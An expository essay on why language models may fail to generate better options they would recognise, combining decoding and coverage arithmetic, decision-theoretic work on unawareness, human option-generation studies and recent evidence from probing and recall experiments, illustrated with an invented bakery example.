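# Narrow option generation in language models and inference-time remedies

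## How a language model generates options and settles on one

Option generation is the part of a decision in which candidate actions or answers first come up, before anyone compares them. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most AI agents, generates options by writing text, and any action it recommends or takes must first appear somewhere in its output. Training makes some candidates come up often and others hardly ever, so models now in use may miss better options that they would choose if someone showed them. If they do, one remedy that avoids retraining would be to widen the range of options when the model is used, through prompting, sampling, search or longer reasoning.

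Psychologists found the same problem in people. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) pointed out that most experiments on decisions give participants a ready list of options, such as a row of buttons, whereas someone who has just missed a train has to think up ways to spend the hour. They define an option as a representation of a candidate for goal-directed action that a person is considering but has not yet decided on. The action need not be feasible, so visiting a museum tomorrow is still an option for someone who doesn't know it will be closed.

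An option is a candidate action or answer that a language model generates in its text. Different wordings of the same proposal, such as "call a repair technician" and "get someone in to fix the oven", count as one option. The option set is all the distinct options that a model, or a system built around it, produces before settling on one.

In an invented example, a bakery's oven fails on the morning of a wedding order. Someone gives a model an account of the morning that stops just before the owner decides what to do, and the model's continuations fall into five options: emergency repair (probability 0.40), a refund (0.25), subcontracting the order to another bakery (0.20), late delivery (0.10) and renting an idle school kitchen (0.05). Suppose the school kitchen is the best of the five.

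### From next-token probabilities to an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Transformers and Large Language Models*, teaching material from Stanford, gives the example of a model answering the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Once the answer has begun with "Charles", the most probable next token is "Darwin". The program around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

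The probability of an option is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that propose it. Suppose one bakery continuation in ten opens with "Ask", and half of those ask the school for its kitchen while the other half ask the couple to accept a late cake. If other openings rarely lead to the kitchen, the probability of that option is about 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. A continuation that opens with "Refund", for example, will rarely propose using the kitchen, because each token conditions the ones after it.

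*OLLM* (2026), which introduces a model built to represent alternative next tokens explicitly, measured the entropy of next-token predictions, a number that grows as probability spreads over more tokens. Predictions were close to certain (under 1 nat) at about 15% of positions and highly ambiguous (over 3 nats, the entropy of a choice among some 20 equally likely tokens) at about 58%. Much of that spread is presumably in wording, since a model can have dozens of ways to phrase "repair the oven" and still have only one plan.

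A decoding strategy is the rule for picking a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes only from the k most probable tokens (top-k) or from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold (top-p). Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, observes that all such rules act on single tokens, so they give the model little ability to stop at a meaningful point, evaluate its plan so far and back up.

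Temperature adjusts how adventurous the sampling is. The model's raw output is a score for each token, and the tutorial *Chapter 11 · Sampling* gives the formula that turns scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(token i) = exp(score of i / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score of j / T) over all tokens j

At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the greedy choice, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. If a single token determined the bakery's option, a temperature of 0.5 would raise emergency repair from 40% to 58% and cut the school kitchen from 5% to 0.9%, while a temperature of 2 would lower repair to 30% and raise the kitchen to about 11%. Real plans span many tokens and temperature affects every one, so its effect on options is less straightforward. A high temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. Lambert, writing about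 sampling during training, warns that very low temperatures can make the samples lose their variety and very high ones can produce too many malformed answers.

### What training does to the probabilities

Pretraining fits a model's next-token probabilities to a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues documents. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since such questions often appear in lists. Lambert also shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush and then continues with text about a governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

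Post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to prompts paired with good replies, so the model learns to imitate those replies. Preference training uses comparisons in which people, or a model standing in for them, mark the better of two replies. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training makes the replies it scores highly more probable. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, adjusts the probabilities directly from the compared pairs, without the second model.

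Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards scores answers with a test instead of by preference. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each, and training raises the probability of the answers that pass. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to add up the primes below 20, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is 77. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run the solution on known inputs.

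Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete example of this process in *Olmo 3*, including the data and the intermediate versions of the model. From one base model they made a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. Both went through all three kinds of post-training. However, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training altogether. "Post-trained" models can therefore differ considerably in how they were trained, and a finding about one recipe may not apply to another.

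Probabilities add up to one, so making some continuations more likely makes others less likely. Sharon describes preference-trained models as prone to collapse towards a few high-probability lines of reasoning. It is an empirical question whether the bakery's kitchen is one of the continuations that become less likely, and whether that matters if it is.

### Two stages, and one answer that merges them

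Deciding well requires producing a set of options that includes a good one, then picking it. A single direct answer combines these steps. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), for instance, an agent's policy is a language model plus its sampling settings, and the agent takes its action from one sampled completion. If the model tells the baker to "call an emergency repair service", the reply doesn't show whether the model almost suggested the school kitchen or would never have suggested it.

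Other systems separate generating options from choosing one. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes a software-engineering agent in which a generator model drafts several candidate next actions at every turn. A selector model reads the transcript and the candidates, but not the reasoning that led to them, and selects exactly one. It is instructed to mark down any candidate that repeats something already shown not to work. An observer of such a system can examine the option set separately from the choice.

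The bookkeeping is then simple. As long as the system returns a member of its own option set,

P(better option returned) = P(generated) × P(selected, given generated)

This is an identity and assumes nothing about how either stage works. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, used it to find where models lose correct answers. Each model wrote three candidates per problem and then chose among them. On 60 mathematics problems, Qwen3-Next had a correct candidate for 38 but picked a wrong one in eight of those cases, so it submitted 30 correct answers. GLM-5 had a correct program for 88 of 100 coding tasks but submitted only 55. In 27 of the 33 lost cases, the selection step returned no valid choice. When the researchers instead chose, from the same candidates, the program that passed the most of the example tests printed with each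 task, 87 of the submissions were correct.

The two factors can also move in opposite directions. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models predict which position a particular Hacker News user would take in a discussion, given that user's earlier comments. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a method that elicits several answers with a probability for each included the true position 73.2% of the time, but the model chose it in only 34.8% of those cases. A method that samples repeatedly and picks the answer the samples agree on included the true position only 33.8% of the time, but chose it in 81% of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives overall accuracies of about 25% and 27%, so the first method was no more accurate despite having more than twice the coverage. Selection is hard in this task because the model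 has only the user's earlier comments to go by, and the results may be very different in tasks where a program can run tests.

### How often a set contains the better option

Coverage is the share of problems on which at least one of k samples is correct or contains the target option; researchers also write it pass@k. For a single problem and independent draws it has a formula. If one draw produces the option with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p, and k draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. So

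coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that none of eight draws produces the school kitchen is 0.95^8, or about 66%, so the chance that it appears at least once is about 34%.

| Option | Chance in one draw | Chance of appearing in eight draws |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency repair | 40% | 98% |
| Refund | 25% | 90% |
| Subcontracting | 20% | 83% |
| Late delivery | 10% | 57% |
| School kitchen | 5% | 34% |

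Eight draws produce between three and four distinct options on average, and the best option is the most likely to be missing. The kitchen needs 14 draws to have a better than even chance of appearing, and 59 to have a 95% chance. If p were zero, it would never appear, however many draws were made.

The formula assumes independent draws, meaning separate runs on the same prompt. Five suggestions in one list aren't independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. Random guessing can also produce high coverage. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice test with four answers per question, where ten random guesses include the right answer 94.37% of the time. Coverage is informative when there are many possible options and few good ones.

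Extra draws don't help by themselves either. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot control, points out that choosing at random between two independent candidates gives exactly the same distribution of actions as drawing one. The same is true of eight candidates. A baker who draws eight suggestions and picks one at random still ends up in the school kitchen 5% of the time. Coverage, the chance that the kitchen is among the suggestions, rises to 34%, but the chance of picking it when it is there falls from 100% with a single draw to about 15%. A selector that picks the kitchen half the time when it is in the set would raise the total to 17%, and a perfect selector would raise it to 34%. If somebody simply adds the kitchen to the list, the selector that picks it half the time reaches 50%.

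With eight draws, even a perfect judge cannot exceed that 34%, because it can only rank the options it is given. This limit matters in practice because an agent cannot take the best action if it never proposes it. Kalis and colleagues likewise write that a person who misses an option "will never be able to act on this possibility".

Some common tests cannot detect narrow option generation. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) studies how models choose actions by listing every admissible next action in the prompt and having the model pick one. The design deliberately keeps language models from proposing candidates, since that would measure the proposer. This is a sensible way to study choice, but a model could get every item right and still fail to propose some of those actions when it has to generate the options itself.

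For the bakery, the first question is whether the model would rank the school kitchen above its own answer if given both. If so, its option generation had, for practical purposes, missed a better option. The second question is whether a different prompt, more samples, a search procedure or longer reasoning would add the kitchen to the options it generates, and whether its final choice would then change.

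## What it means for a model to be unaware of a better option

The bakery's owner might pass up the school kitchen because she thinks the plan is unlikely to work, because she is certain the school would refuse, or because she never thought of it. Decision theorists use "unawareness" only for the last case, which *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

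Choices can reveal whether someone is unaware of an event or certain that it won't happen. Suppose one ticket pays if the school agrees to lend its kitchen and another pays if it refuses. An owner who is certain of a refusal would pay nothing for the first ticket and nearly the full payout for the second. If she is unaware of the whole matter, neither payment affects her preferences. By Schipper's criterion, an agent is unaware of an event when both the event and its negation are "null", meaning that payoffs in either case don't affect her preferences. Zero probability makes only one of the two null. Nobody can offer her the tickets by name, because naming them would make her aware of the possibility. The payments have to be part of something larger, as when an investor buys a firm without perceiving all its opportunities and liabilities.

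### Why standard models of knowledge leave no room for it

Economists usually describe knowledge with a state space, a list of complete descriptions of how the world might be. Some hoped to model unawareness in this framework by dropping the assumption that people who don't know something know that they don't know it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that dropping it is not enough.

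Let E be the event that the school would lend its kitchen, K(E) the states in which the owner knows E, and U(E) the states in which she is unaware of it. The symbol ¬ means "not", ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∅ is the empty set. The proof uses three axioms:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). If she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular, though she may well know that she is missing something.
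- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose she is unaware of E. AU introspection implies that she is also unaware of U(E), and plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E). But KU introspection implies that "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, so she fails to know something that is true in every state. This contradicts necessitation, the assumption in standard models that agents know whatever is true in every state, so she cannot be unaware of anything.

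Weaker assumptions barely help. If we assume only that an agent who knows something also knows whatever follows from it (monotonicity), then an agent who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. If we assume instead that an agent who is aware of something knows at least the trivial truths about it, such as that the kitchen is free if it is free, then an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

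Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same state space as both the analyst's list of possibilities and the agent's. They suggest adding subjective states in which some statements are neither true nor false. Schipper uses a family of state spaces, ordered from poorer to richer. Moving to a poorer space removes the facts that can't be expressed in its vocabulary. The owner's space that morning would contain no statement about the school kitchen, true or false.

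However, the theorem is narrower than its title suggests. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2015) points out that it assumes the three axioms hold in every state, including states included only to represent what the agent imagines. The paper constructs a three-state standard model in which all three axioms hold at the state that describes the actual situation and the agent satisfies necessitation everywhere, yet she is unaware of something.

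### Beliefs after a discovery

Suppose someone now mentions the kitchen. Ordinary Bayesian updating rules possibilities out, and has no step for adding one. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive a rule for additions from axioms about choice. When an agent discovers a new possible consequence, the probabilities of the old states keep their ratios:

π(s) / π(s′) = π\*(s) / π\*(s′)

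Here π is the old probability and π\* the new one. Suppose the owner thought the repair had a 60% chance of succeeding and a 40% chance of failing. She then learns that a repair can also burn out the wiring, and gives that outcome a probability of 10%, which the rule doesn't determine. Her probabilities for success and failure then shrink to 54% and 36%.

A newly discovered act, such as borrowing the kitchen, works differently. It splits each old state s into an event E(s) made of finer states: "the repair succeeds" becomes "the repair succeeds and the school's oven is big enough" and "the repair succeeds and it isn't". The ratios then hold between these events:

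π(s) / π(s′) = π′(E(s)) / π′(E(s′))

where π′ is the probability after the discovery. Hearing of the kitchen leaves the repair's chances at 60 to 40.

Karni and Vierø distinguish this from discovering a link between a known act and a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the practice and the disease but assigned zero probability to a link between them, so they misjudged a familiar option.

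The rule has a weakness that matters for testing models. Halpern and Piermont (2020) argue in *Dynamic Awareness* that becoming aware of something can itself be evidence. An agent who learns of a fact she had missed has reason to think that other people's odd behaviour made sense after all. Likewise, an owner who hears about the kitchen from a friend may infer that the friend thinks well of the idea. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, handles such cases by first extending the old beliefs to the new possibilities and then conditioning on the evidence. In his example, a patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then reveals that C has two variants and that tests exclude one of them. If the patient splits C's probability evenly between the variants, he ends with 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and A is still twice as likely as B.

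### Learning to act when some actions are unknown

These theories describe beliefs. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) ask the more practical question of whether an agent that doesn't know all its actions can still learn to act well. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting step by step, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. They add an "explore" action, such as thinking during a chess game, that leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action.

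Let D(1, t) be the probability that the t-th attempt at exploring succeeds after t − 1 failures, when one action remains to be found. The probability of still not having found it after t attempts is the product

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t))

When no single attempt is certain to succeed, what the agent can learn depends on the sum of D(1, t) over all t. If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to get arbitrarily close to the best achievable average reward, with probability arbitrarily close to one. If the sum is finite and the missing action matters, no method can guarantee this.

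| Chance that attempt t succeeds | Still missing after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

Halpern and colleagues work through the example in the last row. The chance of missing the action never falls below one half, however long the agent explores. The agent knows that there is exactly one more action and what its reward is, but this doesn't help it find the action. Similarly, a mathematician can know what a proof would be worth and have no idea how to prove it.

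Fresh, independent samples from a language model belong in the top row because the chance of finding a given option is the same on every draw. Any option with a positive probability eventually turns up, but this may take a very large number of draws. The learning algorithm in the paper explores until the sum of these chances reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. With one state and a 5% tolerance, that takes 88 draws if the option has a 5% chance per draw, and about 4.4 million if the chance is one in a million. A model that extends one list or one conversation may not stay in the top row. Its chance of finding something new could rise as it rules things out, like that of a person feeling for the power button on a phone, or fall as it starts to repeat itself.

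The agent also can't tell from the inside whether anything is left to find. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, characterises a family of rules for the probability that the next draw is new:

(α × number of distinct items so far + θ) / (number of draws so far + θ)

The parameter θ represents how much the agent expects novelty at the outset, and α represents how much past novelty raises that expectation. If eight draws contained four distinct options and θ = 1, the chance that the ninth is new is 1/9 (11%) with α = 0 and 3/9 (33%) with α = 0.5. Such a rule could help decide when to stop sampling, but it estimates only the chance that the next option is new, and most new options aren't improvements.

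### How people come up with options

Kalis and colleagues define an option by its role in a decision. "Start exercising daily" is a goal for someone who already intends it, a plan for someone who is committed and working out the steps, and an option only while a person is still considering it. Idly imagining an action doesn't make it an option. By the same standard, a model that mentions the school's empty kitchen while describing the neighbourhood hasn't generated the option of using it until its text proposes doing so.

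Options can also contain narrower options. Someone planning a holiday may decide to rent a cottage and then need options for where. A model that writes "find another oven in town" has generated the school kitchen on a coarse count but missed it on a fine one, so whether a model has missed an option depends on how finely one counts them. Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, a reply to Kalis and colleagues, urged researchers to base their definitions on directly observable criteria, because the hidden mental processes are what they are trying to explain.

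People seem to generate options and evaluate them by different means. *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016) reports eight experiments supporting a two-stage account. Actions first come to mind according to how good they have generally been in the past, whatever the present context, and deliberate planning then evaluates those few in light of the situation. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, a later paper from the same group, reports nine more experiments on 3,972 US residents. If this account is right, people are most likely to miss options that are usually poor but happen to be excellent in the case at hand, such as borrowing a school kitchen.

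In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for an important decision of their own. Participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognized as relevant, and rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. Objectives are reasons for choosing an option, but Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, report a similar shortfall for options themselves. When the full set wasn't obvious, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives.

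In *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), simple prompts helped people recover some of the objectives they had missed. The experimenters either supplied category names, or challenged people to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Both approaches increased the number of objectives people listed without changing their quality.

In *Option generation in decision making* (Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä, 2015), however, students who produced more options had a better best option but a lower average quality. The study gave 141 students six minutes each on three problems: parking in a city centre, raising money for a children's charity and saving energy at home. Students who were good at inventing uses for things like bricks and tyres produced more valid options, even after the researchers controlled for memory and other abilities.

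None of this shows that language models share the weakness. They might have inherited it from the human writing they learned from, or they might list options more readily than a student given six minutes to write them down.

### Whether a language model can be unaware of anything

One objection is that a model is never strictly unaware of any option, and that "unaware" just exaggerates "improbable". The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never yields exactly zero, so under plain sampling every possible text has some chance of appearing, including every text that proposes the better option. Top-k, top-p and greedy decoding do exclude some texts, but changing the settings makes those texts possible again.

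The objection confuses two kinds of probability. A 5% chance of writing "use the school kitchen" is different from a 5% belief that the school will say yes, and decision theorists mean the second kind when they contrast low probability with unawareness. A program that typed letters at random would also give every text a positive probability, but nobody would say it had considered every plan. Halpern and colleagues make a related point about people. Every proof technique can be described in English, so a mathematician's potential actions are, in principle, a subset of all English texts, but she is still unaware of most of them.

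A useful definition therefore has to refer to what a model produces with realistic effort. Given a prompt, a way of sampling and a budget of k draws, a model is practically unaware of an option if

1. the option doesn't appear in the k draws, and
2. the model ranks the option above its own answer when shown both.

With a small budget, whether an option appears depends partly on chance, so a tester who wants to describe the model rather than one run should repeat the runs or estimate the option's probability. Even if no kitchen appears in 100 draws, the chance of one could still be nearly 3% per draw. The budget should also match the way people use the system. At a budget of one, a model fails to produce almost every option, and only the recognition test keeps the definition from covering them all.

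Tests can easily overstate how well a model recognizes better options because, as Halpern and Piermont point out, showing it an option also hints that somebody thinks well of it. Sensible precautions are to swap the order of the two options, describe both in equal detail and include weak options that the model also didn't generate. If the model prefers the weak options to its own answer too, it is deferring to suggestions. Reverse Bayesianism offers another check. Mentioning the kitchen shouldn't change the model's estimate of how likely the repair is to work. If it does, the mention conveyed more than the existence of an option.

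This definition departs somewhat from what people usually mean by awareness. Fritz and Lederman distinguish three senses of the word: attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. Inspector Gregory hadn't attended to the dog that did nothing in the night, but he understood once Sherlock Holmes pointed it out. Someone who has never heard of computers, by contrast, lacks the concepts to think about falling computer prices. Practical unawareness is like Gregory's. The model has the concepts, since it ranks the kitchen sensibly when shown it, but it doesn't bring the kitchen up itself.

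Much of the formal literature concerns conception, and not all of its results apply to practical unawareness. When asked whether the school's kitchen is free on Saturday, a practically unaware model may correctly answer yes from the details in the prompt. If that counts as knowing, the model knows something about the option it misses, and the plausibility axiom fails. The impossibility theorem therefore sets no limit on language models. The work on unknown actions applies much better, because it needs only a space of potential actions and a probability of discovery.

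The two kinds of unawareness do the same immediate harm to someone about to make a decision, but they need different remedies. A different prompt or a few more samples might elicit an option that the model merely failed to bring up, but more samples won't supply a concept it lacks. The change of subject is therefore acceptable, as long as nobody uses "unaware" to suggest that the model couldn't have understood the option.

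### Five cases that can look the same

An answer could leave the kitchen out for at least five reasons, which call for different remedies. The outside check in the table is a test, an expert or the eventual outcome, anything that can show which plan is better without relying on the model.

| Case | Where the kitchen appears | Model's ranking when shown it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never generated but recognised | Nowhere in k draws | Above its own answer | Needed to tell whether the model is right |
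| Generated and rejected | Among the options, with a reason against it | Below | Agrees with the model |
| Generated and misjudged | Among the options | Usually below | Favours the kitchen |
| Not recognised even when shown | Nowhere in k draws | Below | Favours the kitchen |
| Considered but unsaid | Only in the hidden reasoning | Either | Needed to tell a sound rejection from a misjudgement |

A model can be right to reject an option. If it lists the kitchen and sets it aside because the school has no licence to sell food, and that is true, the model has worked as it should. If the prompt said that the school does have a licence, the same text is a misjudgement. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer has to check the reason or the result to tell them apart. Sometimes a model passes over the kitchen in a list of eight options but prefers it in a direct comparison with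 the repair. The fault then lies in how the model compared the options, and generating more of them could make the problem worse.

If the model doesn't recognise the kitchen as the better option even when shown it, adding the kitchen to the set of options helps only if something other than the model makes the choice. In the bakery example, that might be the owner, who knows the school's caretaker.

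An option that a model thinks of but doesn't mention is the easiest case to mistake for unawareness. Many current models write out reasoning that users don't see. Suppose the kitchen appears in none of 100 final answers but in the reasoning behind 40 of them. Someone who counted only the answers would wrongly classify the model as practically unaware. Reading the reasoning, when it is available, corrects this mistake. Asking the model afterwards what else it considered is much less reliable, because it can easily compose a plausible list on the spot. An option's absence from the reasoning doesn't prove that the model never considered it, since a written trace may leave out some of the computation that produced the answer.

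These labels describe individual runs, so one model can receive several of them on the same prompt. At 5% per draw, the kitchen is missing from most runs, and when it does appear, the model may choose or reject it. A fair description of the model reports how often the option appears in the reasoning, among the stated options and as the final choice.

### The argument for widening the set

The case for prompting, sampling or searching for more options rests on five premises:

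1. Models fail to produce options that they would rank above their own answers.
2. Post-training makes this worse.
3. Some of the lost options really are better.
4. Methods applied at inference time, when the model's weights are fixed, recover them.
5. Selection then picks them.

If all five hold, a system that widens its option set before choosing will make better decisions without any retraining.

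Premise 1 is about how the model ranks the options, while premise 3 is about which option is actually better. A model might prefer the school kitchen because it sounds resourceful, even though the school's oven might be too small for a wedding cake. If the model's preferences often go wrong in this way, generating more options will add bad ones that it ranks highly.

Premise 2 explains where the narrowness comes from, but the practical conclusion could hold without it. If base models missed the same options, more sampling might still find them. However, assistants would not have lost options their base models had, and going back to the base model would not recover them.

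The last two premises correspond to generation and selection. Even if every premise is true, the gain may be small. Suppose a model misses an option it would prefer on 30% of tasks, the option is actually better in half of those cases, a search finds it half the time, and the selector then picks it half the time. Decisions would improve on fewer than 4% of tasks. The net gain is that figure minus the share of tasks on which the extra candidates lead the selector away from a good answer the model would otherwise have given.

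## Evidence that models recognise options they do not produce

Premise 1 is that models miss options they would rank above their own answers. Most work testing it uses factual questions, because researchers know the right answer in advance and can add it to the candidate answers.

A model may give a wrong answer while also assigning the right one a high probability, such as when it names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but "Olympia" was also likely. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the most probable token matched the right answer on 17.2% of questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, while at least one of the five most probable tokens matched on 57.9%. The test for a match was loose, because a token only had to share three consecutive characters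 with the right answer. Ordinary sampling would also often pick a right answer that wasn't ranked first, so such answers aren't really missing.

### Right answers absent from 1,000 samples

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for answers that models don't produce even when sampled many times. The researchers gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each about 1,700 questions asking who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. Each model wrote one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones at temperature 1 to each question. A larger model marked the answers right or wrong, and the researchers added the right answer to the set if the model hadn't produced it.

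They define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

If K = 1, every right answer scores above every wrong one, which they treat as full knowledge of the fact.

The score can be external or internal. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of writing the answer, with or without an adjustment for length. Another is the probability that the model responds "correct" when shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state, which is the numbers the model computes before producing an output. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly,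 and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model had also produced. If they had included many questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect familiar questions instead of right answers.

The probe ranked answers better than every external score, for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe scored it above every wrong one. Such cases made up 7.2% of questions under a stricter count, which included only questions where no sample contained a correct wording and the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%. All the samples were wrong on 56% of questions, and the 7.2% is about one in eight of those.

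Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the candidates whenever sampling had missed it raised accuracy to 32.0%. Most of the possible improvement therefore depended on right answers that the models had not produced in sampling.

Some of these cases may be luck. If 1,000 samples contain only four distinct wrong answers, a random ranking will put a right answer above all of them one time in five. Treating different wordings as different answers can also exaggerate how many options the model fails to produce. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The official answer, "Volvo Buses", appeared in none of the 1,000 samples, and the probe ranked it first. But the samples did include "Volvo", which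 is the same option.

### Whether the probe's ranking is the model's own

Practical unawareness depends on the model's own ranking, but the 9% figure is based on a probe's ranking, and the probe may detect information that the model cannot use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a hidden state can contain information that the rest of the computation never uses.

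*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the agent started to reason, a probe could decode from its hidden state whether it held the key and whether the door was open, with no errors on new positions. Yet editing hidden states in which such information was easy to read gave only limited control over the agent's next move. Pasting in reasoning from a different decision had a much stronger effect on that move. In three failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway.

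*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes consistently identified the correct option more often than the models chose it, even though the prompt already listed that option. A system could use a probe to choose the answer, but adding an option to the prompt would not have the same effect.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) also questions whether probes find much that the outputs don't already show. It asked models whether proposed answers were valid and compared the scores they gave to "yes" and "no". This comparison scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on a ranking measure where chance is 0.5. Adding a probe raised the score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. If the same holds elsewhere, models do recognise right answers, and asking them can show it. However,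 in the more usual setting where models generate the candidates themselves, ten surface features of the answers did at least as well as probes on new data, so some probes may be detecting what right answers tend to look like.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Outside researchers cannot probe the hidden states of most leading commercial models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared what 13 models could say in different contexts. They count a fact as encoded if, more than half the time, the model can complete the Wikipedia passage the fact came from or answer a question placed at the end of that passage. They count it as known if the model can answer each of four questions more than half the time without the passage. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, two questions would ask for the venue and two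 for the band.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. Failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it recalled 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

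In the same study, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the original text and 74% when it ran in reverse. When multiple-choice questions tested recognition instead, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble producing the answer when the question is reversed.

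This is good evidence that models often know answers they fail to give. It is weaker evidence of how many answers are absent from a model's option set. A model that gives the right answer in three of eight attempts counts as failing to recall the fact, although a few more samples would almost certainly produce it. Multiple choice is also an easy test of recognition, since a model can reach the right answer by ruling out the others. The wrong choices in a reverse question differ from those in a direct one and may be easier to rule out.

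### A one-token cue

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it after hearing its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave a similar cue to 16 open models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. They placed the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They excluded one-token answers because the cue would have revealed the whole answer.

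Across three sets of English trivia and search questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was between 40% and 50% for all but the three weakest models, and it was no smaller for larger models. A random token in the same place made every model less accurate. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, but a generic opening phrase had no effect.

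In 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the first token of the right answer was already among the model's likely first tokens, meaning those that together made up 95% of the probability. The cue still corrected 40% of the other 57%. Trying every likely first token, and counting a success if any of them led to the right answer, would have corrected only 25%.

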